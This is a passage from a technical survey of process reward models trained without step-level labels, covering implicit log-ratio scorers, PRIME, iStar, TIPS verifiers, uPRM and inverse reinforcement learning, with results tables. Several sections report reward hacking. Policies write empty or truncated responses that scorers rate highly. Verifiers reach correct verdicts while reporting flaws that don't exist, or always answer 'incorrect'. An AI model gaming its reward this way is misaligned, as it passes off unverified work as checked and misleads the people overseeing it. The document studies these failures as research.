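Suppose the trained model instead gives the wrong ending 0.9 and the right one 0.1. The two ratios swap, but their average is still 2, so the step's score doesn't change. This happens because averaging the ratio under the reference cancels the reference's probabilities and leaves the sum of the trained model's probabilities over all endings, which is always 1. The identity therefore holds for any two language models, even ones never trained on mathematics, as long as the reference can write everything the trained model can.

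So the identity guarantees that the step scores agree with the model's own rewards for whole solutions, but whether those rewards agree with the answer key depends on training. Even with perfect training, the score would reflect how often the reference model goes on to succeed, so it would still be a kind of step value.

The same identity, applied before the first step, limits how high the rewards can go. If a share p of the reference model's solutions are right, the average reward of those right solutions can be at most β ln(1/p). With p = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the value Yuan and colleagues used, the limit is 0.035, which the sigmoid turns into a 51% chance of being right. The trained model can therefore separate right solutions from wrong ones only by giving the wrong ones rewards well below zero. The limit also varies by problem, from 0.005 when 90% of solutions are right to 0.115 when 10%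 are. This variation matters little for ranking solutions to one problem, but it could matter for ProcessBench, where a single threshold has to work for all problems.

### Between the average and the best case

Yuan and colleagues also prove that q_t lies between the average and the maximum reward of the possible endings:

E_ref[r(y)] ≤ q_t ≤ max r(y).

With the rewards held fixed, q_t approaches the average as β grows and the maximum as β shrinks. These limits correspond to soft and hard Monte Carlo labels. Yuan and colleagues argue that soft labels tend to be too low and hard labels too high, so a score in between could be more accurate than either.

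Where q_t falls between the bounds depends on β. If right endings have a reward of 1, wrong ones have 0, and 30% of endings are right, q_t is 0.42 for β = 1 but 0.94 for β = 0.05. Even if only 1% of endings were right, q_t would be 0.77 at the smaller β. When the reward gap is this large relative to β, the score behaves much like a hard label and is just as lenient towards steps that rarely lead to a right answer. The bounds also concern the model's own rewards, so they don't guarantee that the score is close to the true success rate.

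### Choosing among finished solutions

The experiments provide better support for the method. Yuan and colleagues took 33,000 mathematics problems, had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write eight solutions to each, and trained a copy of that model on the labelled solutions. They then used the trained copy to choose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, scoring each solution by its lowest step reward. Three models of different strengths wrote these solutions. The table gives the average accuracy over the nine combinations of writing model and number of solutions.

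| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no selection | 39.1 |
| AutoPSV, reimplemented | 45.7 |
| Untrained Llama, probabilities alone | 45.8 |
| Math-Shepherd, reimplemented | 47.8 |
| Log ratio, cross-entropy loss | 48.4 |
| Log ratio, DPO loss | 50.4 |

The cross-entropy version matched or exceeded the accuracy of the reimplemented Math-Shepherd with about 1/39 of the compute for collecting data and training. Part of this saving is lost at test time, because scoring uses two models, the trained model and a reference model. With an 8-billion-parameter model writing the solutions, sampling and scoring together took 2.4 times as long as sampling alone, compared with 1.7 times for an ordinary scorer. Yuan and colleagues found that they could usually drop the reference model at test time without losing accuracy.

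That works because a model that has already gone through preference training tends to assign higher probabilities to good steps than to bad ones. In the third row, Llama's own probabilities, with no training on these labels, account for more than half of the improvement over a single attempt. Training on correct answers added another 4.6 points with DPO and 2.6 with cross-entropy. The cross-entropy version did not beat majority voting by itself, but combining the two did better than voting alone.

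More varied training data didn't help. The DPO version averaged 50.4 without additions, 50.1 with Math-Shepherd step labels, 50.2 with general instructions, and 49.9 with coding problems. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their result is weak evidence that step labels are useless, since the labels came from noisy Monte Carlo estimates and another training method might have made better use of them.

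Training a model to score solutions also usually made it worse at writing them. Llama solved 45.2% of the problems before training, but only 25.8% after DPO and 28.6% after cross-entropy. Only the version trained with a loss called KTO improved, to 46.6%, and it was the worst scorer. The declines may have happened because these losses constrain only the ratios. Training can make wrong solutions less likely without making right ones more likely, because the probability it takes away can go to texts outside the data.

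### Updating the scorer during reinforcement learning

A scorer that needs only answer labels can keep learning while the policy trains, since RLVR produces new labelled solutions at every update. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, built a method called PRIME on this observation. The policy, the scorer and the reference all start as copies of one model, so the scorer initially gives every token a reward of zero. Each update then goes as follows:

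1. The policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems, and a program checks the answers.
2. PRIME discards problems whose success rate is too high or too low.
3. The log ratio between the scorer and the reference gives a reward to every token in the remaining solutions.
4. The scorer trains on the same solutions with the cross-entropy loss.
5. PRIME combines the token rewards with the outcome reward into an advantage for each token.
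6. The optimizer updates the policy, with a limit on how far its probabilities can move.

Without discounting, the advantage of token t is

A_t = Σ (r_k − b) + (R − R̄), summed over the tokens k = t, …, T.

Here r_k is the reward of token k, R is the solution's outcome reward, and b and R̄ are the average token reward and average outcome reward in the other three solutions. If three of the four solutions are right, the outcome part is 1 − 2/3 = +0.33 for each right solution and 0 − 1 = −1 for the wrong one. GRPO would use only this part, so every token in a solution would get the same credit. PRIME also uses the first part, which can differ from token to token. Leaving b aside, the first part equals q_T − q_(t−1), the score of the finished solution minus the score just before token t.

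Cui and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model already trained on written solutions, and tested it on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks. After 240 updates, its average accuracy rose from 28.8% to 36.9% with outcome rewards alone and to 41.0% with PRIME. PRIME needed 40% as many updates to reach the same training reward, so training was about twice as fast even though each update took 680 seconds instead of 531.

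The gain depends on the underlying algorithm. The 4.1-point gain came with RLOO, which compares each solution with the average of the others. Adding PRIME's token rewards to GRPO raised the average from 36.1% to 37.8%, and adding them to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) raised it from 35.8% to 39.4%. These figures measure final answers, or tests passed for code, so they don't show whether the policy's steps became more valid.

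The scorer had to be kept up to date as the policy changed. A scorer trained in advance on 500,000 extra solutions was very accurate at first at telling right solutions from wrong ones, but became less accurate as the policy changed. Scorers that continued training became more accurate. Starting the scorer as a copy of the policy was the simplest choice and gave the best results, probably because such a scorer learns only from the policy's own solutions. The scorer's size made little difference. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, average accuracy was 32.0%, 32.6% and 31.8% for scorers of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

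PRIME also trained much faster than VinePPO, which estimates step values from extra rollouts. VinePPO took 13.9 hours to train a 1.1-billion-parameter model for 96 updates and reached 18.4% on MATH problems, while PRIME took 1.2 hours and reached 18.8%.

Another ablation compared two uses of the same scorer. Using the prefix score only as a baseline gives an advantage of R − q_(t−1), while adding up the token rewards gives R + q_T − q_(t−1). The second version did much better in training, which Cui and colleagues take as evidence that implicit PRMs work better as reward models than as value models. But the two formulas differ only by q_T, which is the same for every token in a solution, so the improvement must come from an additional reward for the whole solution, not from a finer division of credit among its steps.

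The same term complicates their theoretical explanation. They describe PRIME as *potential-based reward shaping*, a technique that rewards changes in a running score to speed up learning without changing which policy is best. The best policy is guaranteed to stay the same only if the running score ends at the same value for every solution. In PRIME it ends at q_T, so the policy can gain by writing solutions that the scorer overrates. This would explain why an outdated scorer does so much harm.

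*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that adding up many imperfect rewards lets estimation errors accumulate and lets the policy exploit steps with spuriously high rewards. A later method, *Process Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (PURE), avoids the usual sum for this reason.

### Step rewards for agents

An agent, such as a model that shops on a website, alternates between reasoning and acting, and may take many turns before it succeeds or fails. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, adapted the log ratio to this setting in a method called iStar. A step is one full turn, including both the reasoning and the action, and its reward is

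β log [π_scorer(turn) / π_old(turn)],

where π_old is the policy from just before the update. The scorer trains with the DPO loss on pairs of better and worse attempts at the same task. This works even for tasks without a right answer, provided that something can rank the attempts.

iStar calculates one advantage from the outcome and another from the step reward, each relative to the other attempts in the group, and adds them with a weight α on the second. Unlike in PRIME, the step part includes only the turn's own reward and not the rewards of later turns.

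On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with iStar succeeded on 86.5% of tasks, compared with 81.5% with PRIME and 77.4% with outcome rewards alone. These are averages over three runs, with standard deviations of one to three points. In a separate comparison, rewarding whole turns led to 89.1% success and rewarding single tokens led to 82.0%. This fits the explanation that token rewards are too noisy over long interactions, but each result comes from a single run.

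The gains were smaller in SOTOPIA, a set of simulated social situations where GPT-4o scores the agent from 0 to 10 on how well it achieves its goal. On the hard scenarios, the scores rose from 7.92 to 8.06 and from 6.68 to 7.16, or about 2% and 7%. Liu and colleagues report these gains of 0.14 and 0.48 points as improvements of 14% and 48%.

### Why the total doesn't settle the steps

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, object that the training loss constrains only the sum of a solution's step rewards, while PRIME and ProcessBench use the individual step rewards. A correct three-step solution with a total reward of 0.6 has the same loss whether its steps have rewards of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2; 0, 0 and 0.6; or −0.3, 0.1 and 0.8. The model might put most of the reward on a feature that merely accompanies right answers, such as the formatting of the last line.

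This is consistent with the identity, which ties the score of every step to the rewards of all the whole solutions the reference model could write. Shifting reward from the last step to the first also changes the total for every other solution that begins with the same first step, so a loss over all possible solutions would distinguish the three cases. But training covers perhaps eight solutions per problem, and these soon diverge, so it leaves the division of reward among steps mostly undetermined.

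The remedy is to train on every prefix. Gao and colleagues' Implicit Prefix-Value Reward Model (IPVRM) keeps the log ratio but divides the running score by the number of tokens so far:

v_t = (β/t) × Σ log [π(y_i | earlier tokens) / π_ref(y_i | earlier tokens)], summed over i = 1, …, t.

The loss then compares v_t with the final outcome at every token:

loss = −(1/T) Σ {R log σ(v_t − m) + (1 − R) log[1 − σ(v_t + m)]}, summed over t = 1, …, T.

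Training encourages scores above m throughout right solutions and below −m throughout wrong ones, where the margin m is a positive constant. When the same opening leads to both, its score reflects how often it succeeds, as with Cobbe and colleagues' verifier. IPVRM therefore removes some of the ambiguity about where in a solution the reward belongs, but a high score still doesn't establish that a step is valid.

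Gao and colleagues trained both kinds of log-ratio scorer on the same data. Best-of-N here is the average accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks when the scorer is used to choose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions.

| Base model | ProcessBench F1, whole-solution loss | ProcessBench F1, IPVRM | Best-of-N, whole-solution loss | Best-of-N, IPVRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.4 | 39.1 | 25.1 | 28.1 |
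| Qwen3-8B | 42.2 | 45.6 | 46.7 | 46.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.9 | 34.0 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.0 | 38.3 | 20.3 | 20.7 |

The improvement is mostly in finding errors, which is consistent with the objection, since choosing among finished solutions requires only a good total. The improvement is much smaller for the largest model. The ProcessBench scores also come from each step's own log ratio, which located errors better than the running total. IPVRM's loss trains that ratio only indirectly, through the running total, so training still doesn't fully match use.

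With the smallest Qwen model, changing the weight of different prefixes moved the two test scores in opposite directions. Giving later prefixes more weight raised best-of-N accuracy on MATH from 45.2% to 46.5% but lowered the ProcessBench score from 39.1 to 37.2. Giving earlier prefixes more weight lowered MATH accuracy to 43.1% and raised the ProcessBench score to 40.1.

### Rewards for words the policy didn't write

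A log-ratio scorer gives a probability to every possible next token, including those the policy didn't choose. Gao and colleagues use this in Distribution-Level RL (DistRL), which raises or lowers the probabilities of several likely tokens at each point without extra rollouts. Ordinary outcome rewards still apply to the tokens the policy wrote.

Average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks improved modestly, as measured over eight attempts per problem.

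| Training method | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, outcome rewards only | 14.5 | 33.5 | 9.8 |
| PRIME | 15.2 | 34.4 | 9.2 |
| GRPO with IPVRM | 16.3 | 36.3 | 9.9 |
| DistRL with IPVRM | 16.7 | 37.7 | 10.3 |

Most of the gain for the Qwen models came from the better scorer rather than the extra tokens. The rewards for single tokens were poor predictors of success. Gao and colleagues stopped solutions at random points, tried the five most likely next tokens at each, and let the policy finish. Across 2,500 such branches, the correlation between a token's reward and the final result was 0.02. A weak correlation is unsurprising, since one token seldom decides a long solution and each branch had only one continuation. The running score predicted success better, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.64, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

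Updating the scorer during training also carried a risk not seen in the PRIME results. On Llama-3.2-1B, the scorer's accuracy soon fell towards chance, and the policy ended up worse than with a fixed scorer. This happened because the labels were imbalanced. If the policy solves a problem nine times in ten, a scorer can fit most of its data by rating everything highly. Gao and colleagues used each problem's success rate to give rarer outcomes more weight, so that each wrong solution to such a problem counts nine times as much as each right one. For Qwen3-0.6B, this raised DistRL's accuracy from 15.4% to 16.7%. PRIME's filter, which discards very easy and very hard problems, reduces the same imbalance.

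More data alone did not make the original method good at finding errors. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) retrained the log-ratio scorer from Qwen3-4B as a baseline for a different kind of verifier. Its ProcessBench F1 rose from 26.7 with 3,200 solutions to 41.5 with 197,000. A scorer built from the same model with SCAN's Monte Carlo labels reached 61.7, although the two scorers were almost equal at choosing the best of eight solutions (68.8% and 69.2%). The base model, with no further training, scored 63.8 on ProcessBench when Fan and colleagues asked it to check the steps.

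## Verifiers that write out their checks

The step scorers in the previous two sections assign each step a number without writing out a check. A language model can also check a solution in words, and Qwen3-4B, without further training, located errors better this way than the log-ratio scorer built from it. Fan and colleagues built on this ability with Thinking-Induced Process Supervision (TIPS). The model reads a finished solution, reasons about it in words, labels every step as valid or invalid, and then gives a verdict on whether the final answer is right. Training rewards only the verdict.

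### Rewarding the verdict

For each solution, the model writes a group of checks. A check gets a reward of 1 if its verdict agrees with the answer key and 0 otherwise, regardless of its step labels. GRPO, used here without dividing by the standard deviation, then gives every token in a check the same advantage, so the reasoning and the step labels share the credit for a correct verdict.

The storeroom solution contains the error 4 × 6 = 26. If three of eight checks recompute the product, get 24 and give the verdict "wrong", while the other five miss the error and accept the answer, the mean reward is 0.375. The three careful checks then get an advantage of +0.625 and the others get −0.375. Training on these advantages makes recomputing products more common, although nobody labelled the second step as the mistake.

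However, the reward depends only on the verdict. A check that marked the valid first step as invalid and gave the verdict "wrong" would get the same reward as one that found the real mistake. The problem is worse for the flawed positive, which adds shelves to boxes and still gets 19. A check that spots the invalid addition and concludes that the answer must be wrong gets no reward. The prompt allows the model to mark a step invalid and still accept the answer, but doing so gets no more reward than missing the mistake.

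### What the bound guarantees

Fan and colleagues support the method with an inequality from information theory. Let R be the model's internal representation of the problem and solution before it writes anything, Z the written check, Y the true validity of the steps, and D whether the final answer is right. Then

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R).

The left side is the information about the steps that the check adds to R. H measures uncertainty in bits, where a fair coin toss has 1 bit. P_e is the share of wrong verdicts, and H_b(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The check must carry information about the steps if the model can't guess the verdict at a glance (H(D | R) is large), its verdicts are accurate (H_b(P_e) is small), and the validity of the steps largely determines whether the answer is right (H(D | Y, R) is small).

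The proof has two parts. First, if the model can reach accurate verdicts from R and Z together, but R alone leaves the outcome uncertain, then Z must supply the missing information about the outcome. Second, at most H(D | Y, R) of that information can be about something other than the steps, and the rest must be about the steps, because H(D | Y, R) is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even if the validity of every step were known.

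For example, suppose that half of all solutions contain an invalid step, that a fifth of those still reach the right answer, and that all fully valid solutions reach it. If R carries no information about the outcome, the outcome has 0.97 bits of uncertainty. Subtracting 0.29 bits for verdicts that are wrong 5% of the time and 0.36 bits for the flawed positives leaves 0.32 bits, so the check must carry at least that much information about the steps.

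That is far too little information to locate an error. If these solutions have ten steps, and the first error is equally likely to fall on any of them, finding it takes 2.66 bits on average. The bound cannot guarantee more than 1 bit, because the outcome has only two possible values. If every invalid step led to a wrong answer and every verdict were correct, a check containing only the word "right" or "wrong" would satisfy the bound.

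The inequality also doesn't involve the step labels that the model outputs. A model that labeled every valid step invalid and vice versa would convey complete information about the steps but fail ProcessBench.

The bound also depends on R losing some of the text. If R preserved the whole problem and solution, it would leave no uncertainty about the outcome in this sense, because those two texts determine whether the answer is right, however hard it is to work out. The bound would then guarantee nothing. But the model goes back to the text as it writes, so the case for TIPS rests on its experiments.

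### Finding errors in mathematics

Fan and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-4B on 3,200 solutions to MATH problems, each labelled only by its final answer. The "Thinking" version had already learned to reason at length before answering. Best-of-8 is the average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks when the model chooses among eight solutions written by a 7-billion-parameter policy.

| Version | ProcessBench F1, untrained | ProcessBench F1, TIPS | Best-of-8, untrained | Best-of-8, TIPS |
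|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 63.8 | 77.7 | 71.6 | 72.8 |
| Thinking | 60.3 | 85.2 | 72.8 | 73.3 |

The Thinking version scores 85.2, above a 72-billion-parameter process reward model (78.3) and the much larger GPT-5.4-Instruct (79.4) but below o1-mini (87.9). Training improved its score by 25 points at finding errors but only half a point at choosing solutions, so it could already tell good answers from bad ones. Before training, it could solve 80% of the problems on AIME 2026, yet it scored just 52.1 when checking solutions to grade-school problems. Some of the gain may therefore come from reporting errors properly rather than from noticing more of them.

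Better problem-solving doesn't explain the gain. Ordinary RLVR raised the Instruct version's accuracy on AIME 2026 from 53.3% to 55.8% but lowered its ProcessBench score to 62.8. TIPS left AIME accuracy unchanged and lowered accuracy on HMMT, another competition, from 36.4% to 31.8%.

Two annotators with doctoral-level training also read the Instruct version's checks of 60 ProcessBench solutions. The model located the first error correctly in 47 cases, but its explanation was wrong in nine of those.

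The training depended on written reasoning. When the Instruct version was prompted for labels alone, its score rose by 0.7 points from 47.5, compared with a rise of 13.9 points when it wrote out its reasoning. The accuracy of its verdicts fell by 5.6 points with labels alone but rose by 17.6 points with written reasoning. The label-only outputs hardly varied between samples, which probably left GRPO with few differences to learn from. The ablation is therefore strong evidence that TIPS needs written reasoning, but weaker evidence that label-only scorers can't learn from answers by some other method.

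*RL Tango* (2025) describes an earlier verifier that was trained alongside the policy whose solutions it checked. Its reward was nearly the same, with added credit for correct formatting. At first most solutions were wrong, and the verifier soon learned to answer "incorrect" every time. Giving more weight to the rarer kind of solution fixed this. The verifier scored 43.9 on ProcessBench, but it started from Qwen2.5-7B, a weaker model than those in the table.

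The same work includes a cleaner test, where the policy joins the last letters of a list of words and a program can check every step. The verifier's step labels improved on unseen examples even though training rewarded only its verdicts and formatting. This task is close to the ideal case for the bound because one wrong letter almost always makes the answer wrong.

### Agent tasks

Steps and outcomes are less closely connected when a model uses tools over many turns. An agent can fail because it never looked something up, even if none of its steps was wrong. Fan and colleagues trained verifiers on 2,905 agent attempts and measured how often these verifiers found the first faulty turn. The table shows the change from the untrained model, in percentage points.

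| Model | HotpotQA (questions needing several sources) | GAIA (general assistant tasks) | BFCL (calling software functions) | τ²-Bench (conversations with tools) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B Instruct | +0.8 | +2.4 | +0.8 | +6.0 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | +0.8 | +7.6 | +6.4 | +6.8 | +5.4 |
| Qwen3-8B Thinking | −3.2 | +17.2 | +1.6 | +2.4 | +4.5 |

The 8B model's average gain comes almost entirely from GAIA. On the other three benchmarks, it gained an average of 0.3 points, with a decline on HotpotQA. The best average accuracy after training was only 49.1%. The training attempts came from the same four sources as the test, so these gains are weak evidence of improvement on unfamiliar kinds of agent task.

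### Better verdicts with worse reasons

With TIPS, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's verdicts improved quickly and kept improving, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. A version already trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning improved on both measures and then levelled off. Fan and colleagues think the weaker model learned to recognize solutions that were probably wrong without working out where the errors were.

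They suggest stopping training when verdict accuracy levels off and the checks start getting shorter. This rule needs no step labels, and it limited the damage in their experiments. Shorter checks make sense as a warning sign because a model that has found a shortcut has less need to write out a full check. But the rule would miss a shortcut that kept the checks long, or one that the model learned while verdicts were still improving. Testing on a small set of solutions with labelled steps would be safer.

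Rewarding only the final answer can also worsen a model's reasons in other kinds of judging. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, trained a model to choose the better of two replies and explain why, but rewarded only the choice. The share of human judges' reasons that the model also gave fell from 25% to 21%, and on creative writing from 24% to 17%. Reasons that praised one reply without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62% of the total. Another model, rewarded only when it made the right choice and gave reasons that matched the human ones, chose about as well during training. The share of human reasons it gave rose to 37%, and to 25% on creative writing.

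Verifiers of mathematical proofs can exploit their reward in a similar way, as Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. A verifier that gives a flawed proof the correct low grade gets full reward even if the flaws it reports don't exist. The researchers trained a second model on expert ratings to check whether the reported flaws were real, and multiplied the verifier's reward by that model's score. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as scored by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of grading accuracy, but the verifier had been trained to raise that score. Both remedies require people to judge a verifier's reasons, which TIPS was designed to avoid.

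### Step scores without any answers

In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) train a step scorer (uPRM) without even an answer key. They use a language model's probabilities to decide where the first error most plausibly lies, and train the scorer to match those judgments. Unlike in TIPS, neither the language model nor the scorer writes out any reasoning.

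The language model reads a solution with a "+" after each valid step and a "−" after the first invalid one. Let p⁺ and p⁻ be the probabilities it gives to the two marks after a step, scaled to add up to 1. The score for a first error at step j is

S(j) = log p_j⁻ + Σ log p_t⁺, summed over the steps t < j.

If there is no error, the score is the sum of log p_t⁺ over all steps. Suppose the model reads the solution with 4 × 6 = 26 and gives "+" a probability of 0.9 after the first step, 0.3 after the second and 0.6 after the third.

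| First error | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| Step 2 | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | −0.46 |
| Step 3 | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.11 | −2.23 |
| None | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.16 | −1.82 |

The error is most plausibly in the second step. Gadetsky and colleagues found that scoring solutions together worked better than scoring them one at a time. They put about 13 marked solutions into one text, so that the marks on earlier solutions served as examples for later ones, and then averaged the scores. The scorer learned to propose error positions that made this joint score high.

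The joint score has a loophole. It can be high when the scorer marks every solution as having its first error at step 1, or marks every solution as error-free, because repeated marks are easier to predict. A penalty therefore applies when more than about three-quarters of a batch gets one of these two marks, and another term in the objective keeps the scorer from becoming certain too early.

The team used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct for both roles and trained on the solutions that Lightman and colleagues had collected, without the human labels. ProcessBench F1 was higher on all four sources than when the same model judged each solution separately.

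| Source | Separate judgements | uPRM |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 49.8 | 58.3 |
| MATH | 42.8 | 52.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 29.4 | 42.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 26.6 | 39.8 |

These are large gains without labels, but the scorer is still poor at finding errors. On Omni-MATH, it located the first error in 34% of flawed solutions and passed only 48% of correct ones. It did as well as supervised scorers at choosing among eight solutions, with 60.1% compared with 60.0% for an otherwise identical scorer trained on the human labels. But this test hardly separates the scorers, since all ten scored between 60.0% and 60.8%.

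uPRM's results are more impressive when it supplies the training reward. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math policy averaged 47.3% on three benchmarks after training on uPRM's scores, compared with 43.2% after training on an answer checker. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, training on scores from a matching model built with human labels failed within 50 updates, because the policy learned to write empty or meaningless responses that scored well. Training with uPRM finished without such a collapse.

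The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B did learn to exploit uPRM, by writing one correct opening step and stopping. When given an equation to solve, it wrote only that it would cross-multiply, and received a score of 0.98. Even a verifier that judged the validity of every step correctly could give such a response a high score, because an unfinished solution may contain no invalid step.

### Shared blind spots

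If Qwen2.5-14B treats adding shelves to boxes as valid, nothing in uPRM's training will correct it. TIPS has some protection, because its reward falls when such a mistake leads to wrong verdicts. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem in policies that learn from their own confidence or majority votes. Such rewards reinforce the answers a model already tends to give, which helps when its confident answers tend to be right. In longer training, however, accuracy rose and then fell with every method tested. These results are only an analogy here, because they come from policies rather than step scorers.

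*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence from a comparison of 37 models. Checking helped least when a model checked its own solutions, and most when the solutions came from a different family of models. Stronger solvers were also more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family. On the olympiad proofs in Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at rejecting errors in its own solutions than in those of the other models tested. The policies that learned from uPRM were all from the same family as the scorer, Qwen2.5. Their accuracy still improved, so any shared blind spots didn't cancel the benefit, but final-answer accuracy doesn't measure how many invalid steps the scorer accepted.

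Having a model check the same solution many times removes only some of its checking mistakes. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla et al., 2025) had Qwen3-32B write 16 checks of each solution without seeing the answer, then took a majority vote on every step. The votes agreed with the researchers' own labels on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for a single check. If the errors in single checks were independent, voting would have cut disagreement from 24% to about 1%. Most of the remaining 11% must come from mistakes the checks shared or from steps where the researchers' labels were debatable.

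Even so, a 14-billion-parameter verifier trained on these votes scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, while one trained on checks written with the correct answer in view scored 66.4. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to bias from knowing the answer. Qwen3-32B tended to approve flawed steps in solutions with the right answer and reject sound steps in solutions with the wrong one.

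## Inferring a step reward from expert solutions

For many reasoning tasks, such as financial analysis or analytical writing, no program can check the answer, but experts have written many worked examples. A model can learn to imitate these directly. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) instead finds a reward function under which the expert's behaviour is near optimal, and usually trains a policy on that reward. The policy then gets feedback on its own solutions, including those that differ from anything the expert wrote. If the reward scores individual steps, it is also a process reward model, trained without step labels.

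### Many rewards fit the same expert

The problem has no unique solution. A reward of zero for everything makes every behaviour optimal, including the expert's. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, discuss a less trivial ambiguity. Let Φ give any number to each unfinished solution and zero to each finished one. Replacing the step reward r with

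r′ = r + Φ(after the step) − Φ(before the step)

is potential-based reward shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. Expert solutions can therefore show which whole solutions are good without settling how the reward divides among their steps, much as with log-ratio scorers.

Researchers often learn a reward by training two models against each other. A classifier learns to tell the expert's solutions from the policy's, and the policy learns to write solutions that the classifier mistakes for the expert's. If D is the classifier's probability that a step is the expert's, the step's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which is +2.2 for D = 0.9 and 0 for D = 0.5. Fu and colleagues point out that once the policy matches the expert, an ordinary classifier outputs 0.5 for every step, so its reward is useless for further training. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL),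 builds the policy's probabilities into the classifier so that a reusable reward remains.

### Sorting solutions by the expert's answer

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapted this approach to written reasoning and called it R-AIRL. A classifier that only had to separate expert text from policy text could do so by style, without learning anything about reasoning. R-AIRL therefore sorts solutions mainly by their answers:

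1. The policy writes eight solutions to each problem.
2. The positive set contains the expert's solution and every policy solution with the same final answer.
3. The negative set contains the policy's other solutions and corrupted copies of the expert's solution.
4. The classifier, a language model that outputs one number per token, learns to predict which set a solution came from.
5. The formula above turns its predictions into rewards, and GRPO updates the policy.

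The classifier gets 250 updates before the policy starts training, then three per policy update. It also trains on solutions from earlier rounds so that it can still detect mistakes the policy has stopped making.

Both sets contain text by the policy and text in the expert's style, so style alone does little to distinguish them. For arithmetic, a program makes the corrupted copies by changing an operator, altering a number or swapping the final answer with an earlier result. For the other datasets, a language model writes plausible reasoning that leads to a wrong option.

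In the storeroom problem, six of the policy's eight solutions end in 19, like the expert's. All six count as positive, including the three that add shelves to boxes. Four of the policy's solutions begin with that invalid step, and three of them are positive, so the best prediction for the policy's solutions after the step is 0.75. The reward is +1.1. The classifier is again estimating step value, but with the expert's answer instead of the answer key.

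The corrupted copies can add some information about validity. A changed operator may leave the final answer intact, which gives the classifier a flawed positive labelled as bad. But if the corruption happened to turn 2 × 2 into 2 + 2, the copy's bad label would conflict with the good labels on the three policy solutions that contain the same step.

Fanconi and colleagues tested these choices with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K. Accuracy was 31% without answer agreement and 56% with it. Adding corrupted copies left accuracy at 56–58% but made the classifier better at ranking solutions. With changed operators added, using the classifier to choose among several solutions beat a random choice by 18 points, compared with 8 points with answer agreement alone. The correlation between reward and correctness rose from 0.18 without answer agreement to 0.54 with everything included.

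### Fewer scores, better training

The classifier can learn to score every token, every fifteenth token, or only the last one. Fanconi and colleagues compared all three options on GSM8K, which has human-written solutions, and on two datasets with solutions written by language models: MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, and MedReason, which has medical exam questions. The table gives single-attempt accuracy, with margins of error of roughly two points. The last column gives the accuracy after training with an ordinary answer checker.

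| Dataset | Policy | Imitation | Last token | Every 15th token | Every token | Answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 89.6 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 43.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama-3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 48.4 |
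| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 53.5 | 55.1 | 57.1 |
| MedReason | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 66.3 | 66.5 | 69.2 |
| MedReason | Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 76.3 | 75.1 | 82.8 |
| MedReason | Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.2 | 71.8 |

R-AIRL beat imitation in seven of the nine settings when Fanconi and colleagues used the best of its three versions in each. The version that scores only the last token would have beaten imitation in the same seven. Its gains were about 14 to 16 points on GSM8K. On the other two datasets, its gains were under two points, and Llama did worse than with imitation.

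Imitation can also be a weak baseline for a model that already follows instructions well. In *rePIRL*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that imitating solutions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet lowered a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 28.4% to 20.6%.

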